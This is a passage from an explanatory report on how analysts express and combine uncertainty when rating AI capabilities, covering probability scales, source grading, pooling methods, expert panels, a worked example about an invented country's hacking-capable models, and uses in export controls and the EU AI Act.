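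British analysts choose between high, moderate and low confidence based on the information itself, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it. They would often give an assessment of a secret AI programme a low confidence rating, however well they had reasoned, because they have little information and the models may improve within months. The Nuclear Notebook expresses this kind of confidence, without giving a likelihood, when it ranks countries by how far its writers trust their own figures for each one.

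### Grading the source and the information

An analyst uses the Admiralty code, named after the former British naval ministry and still used in NATO countries, to grade a single report before she draws any conclusion. She gives the source a letter and the information a number.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
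| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

An analyst would rate gossip B5 if it came from a former employee who has usually been right but contradicted what the analyst already knew. A photograph of a server rack in Shanghai, posted by an anonymous user, would be rated F1 if the manufacturer confirmed the serial number. If the code had only one grade, the analyst would have to choose between discarding good information from an unknown source and trusting bad information from a familiar one.

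F and 6 mean "undetermined", so F is not a worse rating than E. A rating of 1, for confirmed information, can also mislead, because several newspapers may seem to confirm one another when they all relied on the same indictment. This is a real risk with reports of chip smuggling.

### What "likely" means in Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI labels the figures in its database of AI models "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", depending on how large the error could be. Each label means there is a 90% chance that the true value lies within a certain factor of the estimate, which is 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative".

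In an American intelligence report, "likely" means that a statement has a 55–80% probability of being true. To compare the two systems, an analyst needs a statement to rate, such as that a model's training compute exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the estimate is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its possible errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Epoch AI's label | 90% interval (FLOP) | Chance of more than 10²⁶ | US term |
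|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶ | 85% | very likely |
| Likely | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁷ | 69% | likely |
| Speculative | 6.5 × 10²⁴ to 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 63% | likely |

The match in the middle row is a coincidence, because the same "Likely" label would mean a 95% chance of exceeding 10²⁶ if the estimate were 10²⁷. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* ask analysts to explain any probability language outside the Yardstick. It would be sensible to do the same when quoting Epoch AI's labels to an official.

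Each record has only one label, although it can contain three uncertain values: training compute, the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset. Epoch AI chooses the label that fits the most uncertain of them. If a developer publishes its model's exact parameter count but nothing about the training, the record may be "Speculative" because of the compute estimate, and a reader who only wants the parameter count will trust it too little. Blank entries don't count, so a record could go from "Speculative" to "Confident" if Epoch AI deleted the least certain estimate, even though readers would have less information.

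Epoch AI labels values "Confident" if developers report them directly or if it can calculate them without assumptions. Estimates that rely on a guess about utilisation usually get the same label, because utilisation typically falls within a narrow range. An unreported number format, as with MedBERT, is the kind of doubt that moves a record to "Likely".

### Confidence triplets

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes replacing the single probability with three numbers. The paper is about catastrophes ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes one), but his method can be used for any claim on which evidence is scarce.

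He starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides: one has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a third is a reasonable guess. But you have proof of only one star among six sides, and up to four sides could have one. A triplet keeps these answers apart:

[C, N, I], with C + N + I = 1

C is the certainty that the claim is true, N the certainty that it is false, and I is ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Three measures follow from it:

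Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

Belief in a star is 17%, its plausibility is 67% and its probability is 33%.

Another example, again with invented numbers, is the claim that a developer has an unreleased model that can complete the simulated network attack. An outside tester who has worked inside the company gives the triplet [0.75, 0.25, 0]. She says she knows everything relevant, so belief, plausibility and probability are all 75%.

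An official may doubt that she saw as much as she thinks. Lohn's method lets him discount her answer by multiplying C and N by her reliability and moving the rest to ignorance. If he considers her 40% reliable, he gets

[0.75 × 0.4, 0.25 × 0.4, 1 − 0.4] = [0.3, 0.1, 0.6]

The probability is still 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%, so the claim is "likely" in both cases. But belief has fallen to 30% and plausibility has risen to 90%. The wide gap between them indicates "low confidence" and quantifies it at 60 percentage points.

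Triplets can also show what people disagree about. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and a group of worried experts put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same level of belief. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' figure, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the worried experts' figure. People with these triplets would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is, but disagree on how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown. This is only a possibility, because the researchers never asked for triplets, and Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest different levels of belief.

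When ignorance is large, small changes in the inputs can change the probability a lot. A triplet of [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 25%, but raising C to 0.002 and lowering I by the same amount gives 40%. If the analyst started from the original triplet and split her ignorance evenly between true and false, she would get almost 50%. With so little evidence, she would do better to report the belief and the plausibility without the probability.

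Lohn acknowledges that experts would still be putting numbers on things they can't know. They might do it less accurately than with probabilities, which they have more practice estimating. He also says he has not yet seen anyone apply these measures to AI risk. But an official who asks how likely something is can get much of the benefit without formulas by also asking how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is.

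### How readers understand the words

A scale only works if readers know what its words mean. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested the American directive's terms in an online experiment with 924 people. One group saw only the words. A second saw the range in brackets after each word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A third could click a link to the full table, and a fourth could move the mouse over a term to see its range.

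Readers' interpretations agreed with the directive's ranges 32% of the time on average with words alone, and 66% with the range in brackets. The link and the mouse-over text didn't help substantially. An explanatory table at the front of a report probably won't help much either, since readers also have to go and look at it.

David Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, found a similar effect in 24 countries using sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and printing numbers next to the words narrowed the gap. If the same happens with AI ratings, a reader told that a secret programme is "very unlikely" will worry more than the analyst does, and one told it is "very likely" will worry less.

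Neither experiment included officials who read intelligence reports for a living, and such officials may do better. But adding the numbers takes only a few characters per sentence, so analysts have little reason to wait for a study of those officials. Even with the numbers in front of them, readers in Wintle's study missed the intended range about a third of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts are

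Readers also need to know whether things called "likely" usually happen. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compares 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. It measures calibration (how closely the stated probabilities matched how often the events occurred) and discrimination (how well analysts separated events that would happen from those that would not).

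The analysts did very well on both. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought probable happened even more often than they had forecast, and those they thought improbable happened less often. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered more for policy, probably because people remember confident mistakes on important subjects. Even so, they made few forecasts between 40% and 60%. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

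These results are encouraging, but they don't show that estimates of hidden AI programmes are equally good. Mandel and Barnes could score only forecasts whose outcomes became known. A claim about a secret programme may never be settled, so the analyst gets no feedback. A claim about a developer's next model is easier to check, because outsiders can often test the model once it is released. A rating body could record and score such claims, but it would need a lot of them. If it calls ten claims "likely" and each has a 65% chance of being true, there is a 25% chance that five or fewer turn out to be true.

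The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former US analyst, argues that seven bands are too many. The author, who has written or edited thousands of assessments, says that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and proposes four broader bands as easier for analysts to use. The author also objects that the present scale demands judgements to within five percentage points, but only the bands at the two ends are that narrow, and those for "unlikely" and "likely" are each 25 points wide.

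The Canadian results are also a reason to keep the finer scale. If analysts are good at telling more likely events from less likely ones, they can convey less of what they know on a coarser scale. An official may act differently on a 60% chance that a rival has a dangerous model than on a 90% chance. However, if analysts do ignore the scale, its extra detail has no effect on their ratings.

### Do separate confidence levels help?

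The National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence staff, argues for rating confidence as high, moderate or low by explicit criteria. Analysts can then convey how certain they are of their data, sources, assumptions and methods, and readers can see which judgements have better support. The university also concludes that US intelligence agencies have generally not used the levels this way, and that attempts to correct this have largely failed.

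Likelihood and confidence are hard to separate partly because the same evidence affects both. Suppose a source says that a developer has a certain capability. The analyst would put the probability at 90% if she fully trusted the source, but she has doubts and lowers it to 65%. She writes "likely" and adds "low confidence" because the source is weak. The minister reading her report sees "low confidence" and lowers the probability again, perhaps to 40%, so the two of them have discounted it twice for the same weakness.

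When an analyst gives a confidence level but no likelihood, readers can mistake confidence for likelihood. "We judge with high confidence that the developer has this capability" sounds nearly certain, but the analyst may have meant only that her sources are good. The "moderate confidence" in the 2002 judgement on Iraq's nuclear programme was ambiguous in the same way.

Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as the directive requires, is a weak remedy because it doesn't explain the difference to a reader who doesn't know it. The British practice of adding a reason for the confidence level is better. An official who reads only "low confidence" knows to be careful. If the report adds "Both sources are anonymous and neither has used the model," she also knows what is wrong and can see that an interview with someone who has used it would help.

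ODNI also expects analysts to say, where appropriate, what evidence would change their uncertainty. For a fast-moving subject like AI, this information is probably more useful than the confidence level. An analyst could write that the probability is 65%, that a planned outside test should settle the question within a month, and that she expects to end up below 20% or above 90%. A reader would then know how unstable the estimate is without interpreting a "low" confidence rating.

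The three levels are still worth keeping because an official with forty judgements on her desk can't read forty explanations, but she can use the levels to decide which judgements to question first. The levels work best as short labels for reasons the analyst has also written down.

### A sentence about China

In its March 2026 annual threat assessment for Congress, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and says that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. It gives no likelihood or confidence level for either claim.

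Other parts of the same document do use the scale. For example, cyber attackers "almost certainly" will continue their activities, and Chinese officials "probably" fear a planned American missile shield, which is "likely" driving their approach to arms control talks. The statement about Chinese officials mixes terms from the directive's two rows, which analysts are supposed to avoid unless they explain that the terms mean the same thing. If its first claim has a probability of 55–80%, and the second has the same probability given the first, the chance that both are true is 30–64%, so the whole statement could be "unlikely".

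In their 2025 assessment, the agencies also used the scale for China's AI plans. They wrote that China "almost certainly" (a probability of 95–99%) had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. In 2026 they dropped the qualifier and stated the aim as fact. Under the directive, analysts should explain changes in their major judgements, but the passage on AI contains no explanation for this one. New evidence may have removed the remaining doubt, or an editor may have cut the qualifier to save space.

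The missing qualifier matters less than how little the passage says. China has published its ambition to lead in AI, so near certainty about the aim is reasonable. "Most capable competitor" is much vaguer. It puts China second, but would be equally true if China were one month or five years behind. The reader also can't tell whether it refers to the best models, the number of chips or how widely companies use AI. The next sentence lists talent, data, government funding and partnerships, most of which are resources. An official could learn something about China's aims and resources from the passage, but almost nothing about what its models can do.

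The agencies may say more in the classified version, which they offer to policymakers. But the public evidence alone would have supported a better sentence. With the tests of published models that CAISI and others had carried out by late 2026, an analyst could write:

"China's best published models very likely (80–95%) trail the best published American ones by four to nine months. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because outside testers have run the models themselves but the size of the gap depends on the choice of tests. We cannot determine whether China has a stronger model that it has not published."

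The probability in this example is illustrative. An official could still check the first sentence against new test results, and she would know from the last sentence that nobody had ruled out a secret programme.

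## Combining sources and analysts into one rating

An analyst's sources or colleagues often disagree. Two estimates of the same stock of chips may overlap only partly, and five experts may give five different grades. How the analyst combines them can make the result look more or less certain, even with no new evidence.

### Three ways to pool two ranges

Suppose two teams estimate how many AI chips Velmark, an invented country, has. One uses trade records and gives a 90% interval of 60,000 to 140,000 H100e. The other uses satellite images and gives 100,000 to 220,000. For simplicity, assume both teams' errors follow a bell curve, so their best guesses are the midpoints, 100,000 and 160,000.

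*Averaging draws* means that a computer picks a random value from each team's distribution, averages the two and repeats this thousands of times. A high value from one team often meets a middling or low value from the other, so extreme results become rarer. The interval extends on each side of the middle by

½ × √(40,000² + 60,000²) ≈ 36,000

*Mixing the distributions* means that the computer repeatedly picks one team at random and draws a value from that team's distribution. Because it never averages the teams' values, the result includes extreme values from both.

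*Weighting by precision* gives more influence to the team with the narrower interval. Each weight is proportional to 1 / (half the interval's width)², which comes to 69% for the trade records and 31% for the satellite images. The combined interval extends on each side by

1 / √(1/40,000² + 1/60,000²) ≈ 33,000

| Estimate | Median | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade records alone | 100,000 | 60,000 to 140,000 | 80,000 |
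| Satellite images alone | 160,000 | 100,000 to 220,000 | 120,000 |
| Averaging draws | 130,000 | 94,000 to 166,000 | 72,000 |
| Mixing | 124,000 | 68,000 to 207,000 | 139,000 |
| Weighting by precision | 118,000 | 85,000 to 152,000 | 67,000 |

Averaging and precision weighting both give a narrower interval than either team had. Mixing gives a wider one because it keeps the teams' disagreement.

The narrowing is justified only if the teams' errors are independent. Suppose the satellite team had copied the other team's range of 60,000 to 140,000. Averaging independent draws from the two identical ranges would still narrow the result to 72,000 to 128,000, and so would precision weighting, even though the copy adds no information. Mixing would leave the range unchanged. In the original example, if both teams' errors always went in the same direction and to the same degree, the precision-weighted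 interval would contain the true figure only 76% of the time instead of 90%.

Precision weighting also rewards overconfidence. If the trade team halved its interval without any new evidence, its weight would rise from 69% to 90%.

Mixing the teams' distributions assumes that one of them is right and that the analyst doesn't know which. This is too cautious when two teams have worked independently, because their agreement should make her more certain.

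Epoch AI used two routes to estimate the number of chips smuggled to China, and combined them by averaging draws with unequal weights. An equal mixture of the two estimates would give a wider range, roughly 200,000 to 2 million H100e instead of the published 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI did avoid making the range too narrow within the resale route. It split 2025 into three periods and included a random shock that raises or lowers all three together, because adding up independent draws would have made the year's total look too certain. A modeller could link the two routes in the same way.

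### Listing rival explanations

Pooling works when everyone is estimating the same quantity, but analysts may also disagree about what their evidence means, and they can't average different explanations. Suppose a former contractor claims that Velmark has a secret model that can break into company networks. He might be right, he might have seen the country's published model working with better tools, or the government might have asked him to spread the story.

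For such cases, intelligence agencies teach a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, set it out in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst writes the rival explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She then rates, row by row, how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 for "highly inconsistent" to 2 for "highly consistent".

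Next, she removes the items that fit every explanation about equally well, such as a secretive government's silence, because they can't help her choose. She adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation and ranks the one with the least against it first. Finally, she checks whether the ranking depends on a few items and notes what to watch for in future.

Ignoring the positive ratings can favour an explanation that almost nothing supports. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which one explanation has the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and its rival has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The rival wins because its only negative rating is −1. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misuse of the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but a single piece of evidence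 rarely disproves a claim about a particular weapons programme.

### Does the method improve judgement?

A 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques like this one, but researchers had hardly tested whether the techniques worked. Mandel and colleagues ran an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, were trained in ACH and had to use it, while the others could work as they liked.

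Each analyst had to judge how likely a detainee was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. They knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, if the characteristics are independent within each tribe. The ACH group's answers were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33. Each analyst's four probabilities should add up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other.

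The ACH group was much better at recognising which characteristics were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 for the other group. Yet within the ACH group, those who recognised the useful evidence were hardly any more accurate than those who didn't. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied how the same 50 people had worked. ACH users were less likely to take the sizes of the tribes into account, according to a summary by Karvetski and Mandel (2020) in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*.

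Real analysts seldom get exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel tried vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether gang members or street artists had painted some graffiti. The evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants graded on the Admiralty code. ACH users were no more consistent than people without a method, and they tended to rate evidence that favoured neither explanation as if it favoured one. These participants weren't analysts, and the analysts in the earlier experiment averaged only 14 months' experience. ACH might still help experts with real cases, but its supporters would need to show that it does.

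Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. An analyst who gives each newspaper article its own row could therefore count the same indictment several times.

Language models can use such methods too. *Before the Action* (2026) tests 15 models on 988 cases, with and without a library of 12 structured techniques that includes ACH. It calls the techniques' effect "conditional", so an agency shouldn't assume that they will improve a model's hypotheses.

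An analyst should probably keep the list of rival explanations and drop the scoring. For each item of evidence, she can estimate how likely she would be to see it if each explanation were true, and then use Bayes' rule. The items that matter are those whose likelihood differs a lot between explanations.

Mandel and colleagues found that simple arithmetic helped much more than ACH. They first corrected each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%. For instance, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the researchers subtracted 5 points from each. This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, which is 61% below the original error.

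Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people, so a small agency could get much of it by asking three people instead of one. Averaging random numbers improved their accuracy to a similar degree, so much of the gain came from cancelling noise rather than pooling knowledge. But averaging improved the ranking of the four tribes only when the numbers came from analysts.

### Expert panels

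Experts on a panel should score independently before they talk, because the first confident speaker can sway the others. In a Delphi study, the organiser then shows everyone the anonymous scores and the reasons for them, and the experts can revise their answers, usually over two or more rounds. An expert who knows something the others don't can change their minds, whatever her rank. But experts may also move towards the middle just to avoid standing out, so the organiser should publish the first-round scores with the final ones.

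*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests a Delphi study in which language models play all the experts and give probabilities for the separate claims in an argument that an AI system is safe. Other people can rerun such a panel and read its reasoning, which they can't do with human experts. But models with similar training data may share the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them could be no better evidence than agreement between two analysts who have read the same article.

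Barrett and colleagues also show how quickly confidence falls when a conclusion depends on several claims. The panel has to be about 99.3% sure of each of seven independent claims to be 95% sure of a conclusion that requires all of them, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If it is 90% sure of each, the conclusion has a probability of only 48%, so a panel may agree on every step of an argument and still have little reason to believe the conclusion.

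Panels usually report the median, because one extreme score hardly affects it. They should report the spread as well. If five experts score a developer at 0.3 and five at 0.7, the median is 0.5, a score that none of them gave.

The choice of panel members can matter as much as the method of combining their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when three groups expected an AI model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median answer was 2028 among "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups expected AI to manage three- to four-hour tasks by the end of 2026, so they disagreed mainly about progress after that.

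Panels can also be badly wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

Expert opinion is nearly all the evidence available on some developers. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, predicts when new AI laboratories will have a leading model. To count, a laboratory that releases models must reach the top five of a recognised index. If a laboratory releases nothing, FutureSearch relies on press reports and independent experts. The experts may depend on the same press reports, in which case they add their judgement but no new facts.

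### Frontier Watch's Singularity Index

Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, describes a small panel that scores the whole field instead of one developer. Its Singularity Index is meant to show how far AI has progressed toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the threshold of superintelligence. Experts score five areas, including reasoning, autonomy and computing power, and reasoning counts most. They also assess governance and international competition, but these don't affect the index.

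Each expert works alone, and the organisers publish only the median and the spread. They promise not to publish a reading until at least ten qualified people have responded. Yet Caruso links to a preliminary public reading but does not say how many responses it is based on.

Caruso argues for the index on the grounds that people who run or invest in AI companies profit when others believe their forecasts. He cites Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank, who said in 2024 that superintelligence was about ten years away and by mid-2026 that it was about two. Son explained that he had deliberately overstated the first figure. Caruso also accuses OpenAI's Sam Altman of using "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean materially different things, and Elon Musk of repeatedly changing his predicted date while raising money for xAI.

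These are good reasons to distrust such forecasts, but they don't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. Son says his own first estimate was too cautious. People inside the companies also know about unreleased models, so a panel that excludes them avoids the influence of their incentives but also loses that information.

Caruso also acknowledges that the threshold has no precise definition, so two experts who agree about today's models could give different scores because they imagine different end points. He considers the choice of experts the biggest problem, since a small group may not be representative and its members may share the same assumptions.

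Caruso also has a financial interest. His company, Q16, publishes the basic reading for free but charges for the analysis behind it. He argues that this rewards accuracy rather than any particular date. That may be true in the long run, but a dramatic change in the index could also attract subscribers before anyone can check it.

Q16's first full cycle was planned for October 2026. There was no sign of published results by early December, so for now the index is more useful as an example of how to design a panel than as evidence about AI.

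### A complete rating of Velmark

Suppose an analyst has to rate how well Velmark's AI models can hack without human help. All the evidence and probabilities in this example are invented. Levels 1 and 2 of her scale cover simpler tasks, and the others are:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 3 | completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least one of ten attempts |
| 4 | completes it in at least five of ten attempts |
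| 5 | completes it in at least five of ten attempts against active defenders |

She starts with the chips. Both teams took the type of chip from the same brochure, so their estimates could share an error. She therefore uses the mixed range of 68,000 to 207,000 H100e. If Velmark used all of them for one 90-day training run at 40% utilisation, the run would use 4 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Its best published model used about 10²⁶ FLOP. Velmark could therefore have trained a much larger model, though the chips don't show that it did. The other two pooling methods would lead her to the same conclusion.

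Outside testers ran the published model, and it completed the attack in two of ten attempts, which puts it at level 3. A model that succeeds half the time would succeed in two or fewer of ten attempts in only about 5% of such tests, so the published model is probably below level 4 with the tools the testers gave it, though better tools might raise its score.

The analyst now has to consider unpublished models. Based on the chips, the test and how far other developers' internal models tend to be ahead of their published ones, she thinks Velmark's best model has a 70% chance of being at level 3, a 25% chance of being at level 4 and a 5% chance of being at level 5.

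The government doesn't answer the analyst's questions. She thinks it would stay silent 80% of the time if its best model were at level 3 and 90% of the time if it had a better one, so its silence barely changes her estimate.

The last piece of evidence is the contractor's claim that a secret model completes the attack in most attempts. Nobody has confirmed it, and he is anonymous, so she grades it F3 on the Admiralty code: she can't judge his reliability, but the claim is possibly true. She thinks such a claim would appear 30% of the time if Velmark had a model at level 4 or 5. It would appear 15% of the time if it didn't, since people exaggerate and confuse one model with another. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities, which are rounded:

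| Velmark's best model | At the start | After the silence | After the contractor's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 70% | 67% | 51% |
| Level 4 | 25% | 27% | 41% |
| Level 5 | 5% | 5% | 8% |

She puts the chance of a model at level 4 or above at 49%. Two colleagues accept all her other numbers but disagree with her about the contractor's claim. One thinks he would be equally likely to make it whether or not it was true, and gets 33%. The other thinks he would be five times as likely to make it if it was true, and gets 71%. The median of the three estimates is 49% and the average is 51%, but reporting either figure alone would hide how much the rating depends on one anonymous contractor.

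The rating could then read:

| Part of the rating | Entry |
|---|---|
| Best published model | level 3 |
| Best model, published or not | level 3 to 4 |
| Likelihood | There is a roughly even chance (49%) that Velmark has a model at level 4 or above. The three analysts' estimates range from 33% to 71%. |
| Analytic confidence | Low. The evidence for a better model comes mainly from one anonymous source, and nobody outside has tested such a model. |
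| What would change the rating | If any Velmark model completed the attack in at least five of ten attempts in an outside test, the range would rise to level 4 to 5. |

She marks four items as undetermined:

- whether Velmark has an unpublished model that is better than its published one
- how its models perform against active defenders
- whether it has stolen the weights of a foreign model
- whether it intends to use its models for attacks.

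The analyst puts 92% of her probability on levels 3 to 4 and the other 8% on level 5. She should mention that 8% to an official who is worried about the worst case. The contractor's claim raised her estimate of the chance of a better model from 33% to 49%, but she would have given the same range without it.

The easiest next step is to test the published model again with better tools, because outsiders can do this without Velmark's help. If the model succeeds in five of ten attempts, the range rises to level 4 to 5, and the contractor may have been describing that model. If it again succeeds in only two, the range stays at level 3 to 4, because the new test would reveal little about models that Velmark hasn't published.

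## How governments and regulators use the ratings

An official who reads that there is a 49% chance that Velmark has a model at level 4 or above still has to decide what to do. Her decision should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which the rating doesn't measure.

### When a probability is high enough

She can make two mistakes. A false alarm means acting against a capability that doesn't exist, and a miss means doing nothing about one that does. If p is the probability that the capability exists, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm) and waiting has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

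p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. With invented costs, three readers of the Velmark rating might reason like this:

| Possible action | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Decision at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power company strengthens its network defences | 9 times | 10% | act |
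| A trade ministry restricts chip sales to Velmark | equal | 50% | wait, but only just |
| A government sabotages Velmark's data centres | one quarter | 80% | wait |

The analysts' estimates ranged from 33% to 71%. This disagreement doesn't affect the power company or the government considering sabotage, because all three estimates fall on the same side of each one's threshold. The trade ministry's decision, however, depends on which estimate it uses. If either mistake would cost the ministry $100 million, a conclusive test would be worth up to $49 million, minus the cost of waiting for it.

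Readers also need the probability of the level that matters to them. A power company with active defenders should worry mainly about level 5. The analyst put the probability of level 5 at 8%, which is below the company's threshold of 10%, so the company wouldn't act. It could not have worked this out from the grade "level 3 to 4".

The rule assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If better defences would prevent only half of it, the power company's threshold would rise from 10% to 1 / (1 + 4.5), or about 18%.

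### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow Chinese AI development. Estimates of China's compute influence how much the US government spends on enforcement and where it sets the limits.

CNAS used its smuggling estimate to argue for more enforcement. It calculated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. It recommended that Congress raise the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested for 2026.

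The case for the $122 million increase hardly depends on where in this very wide range the true figure falls. According to CNAS, several documented cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, so collecting one such penalty would pay for the increase. The range matters much more for judging whether the controls work. If smuggling supplied 1% of the new training compute, it barely weakened the controls, but if it supplied 40%, the controls failed seriously.

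The SCALE Act, which Representative John Moolenaar introduced in April 2026, would give such estimates a more direct role. It would tie the limit on chip exports to what adversaries can produce, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Officials would need an estimate of Chinese production to know which American chips to restrict. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. But a limit based on the quality of Huawei's best chip could be quite different from one based on the number of chips it makes.

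If the limit rises with Chinese production, overestimating that production would let American companies sell better chips to China. Chipmakers would have a reason to argue for high estimates, and supporters of strict controls would have a reason to argue for low ones. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee approved that same month, largely avoids this problem because it names products. It would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and let Congress veto licences for the older H200.

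The capability gap is harder to use because nobody can observe how large it would be without export controls. A supporter of the controls can cite CAISI's eight-month gap as evidence that they work, and an opponent can say that China would be further behind if they worked. When DeepSeek released V4, it said that a shortage of high-end compute severely limited how many people could use the larger version. This suggests that the controls make it harder to serve customers, but it's weaker evidence about their effect on training.

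Transformer also reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suspected DeepSeek of training V4 on banned Blackwell chips because the company gave so little detail about the training. Leading developers often withhold such details, so the lack of detail alone should only slightly raise the probability that DeepSeek used the chips.

#### What the 2025 AI Action Plan asks for

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. It asks intelligence agencies to work with the Energy Department and White House offices to collect intelligence on leading foreign AI projects that may affect national security. The research institute IAPS noted in its response that DeepSeek had caught policymakers off guard. Intelligence on these projects could reveal things that can't be learned from chip counts,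 such as whether a project has stolen weights.

The plan also tells agencies to test American models for national security risks. Its rationale, quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, is that these risks are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". This forecast is sensible if other countries follow the same path a few months later, but it would miss a capability that another country develops first.

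According to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026), CAISI's official tasks include leading the evaluation of American and adversary AI systems, as well as unclassified testing for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The government has to rely on its intelligence agencies for information about unpublished foreign models.

### The European Union's threshold

The European Union's AI Act treats the amount of computation used to train a model as evidence of its capability. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The official text is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

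The provider, usually the model's developer, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Companies reserve chips long before a large training run, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, so they may have to notify the Commission before training is finished. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the classification stands if its arguments are weak, so a provider that withholds supporting information hurts its own case.

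If a provider stays silent, the Commission has several options:

- It can classify a model that it learns about in another way, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.
- It can demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, under the European Commission's *Article 91*.
- If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and request access to the model and its source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*.
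- It can fine a provider that doesn't answer, or that gives incomplete or misleading answers, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

This sequence fits the decision rule. A letter does little harm to an innocent company, so a small suspicion is enough to justify one. A large fine or a ban would do much more harm, so it should require a much higher probability that the suspicion is correct.

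The Commission would struggle to check the notifications from outside. A developer training a model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, as in the Colossus 2 example, would need only about 1,600 H100s to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of almost 700 times as many. A cluster of 1,600 chips could be in an ordinary data centre that nobody would notice in satellite images.

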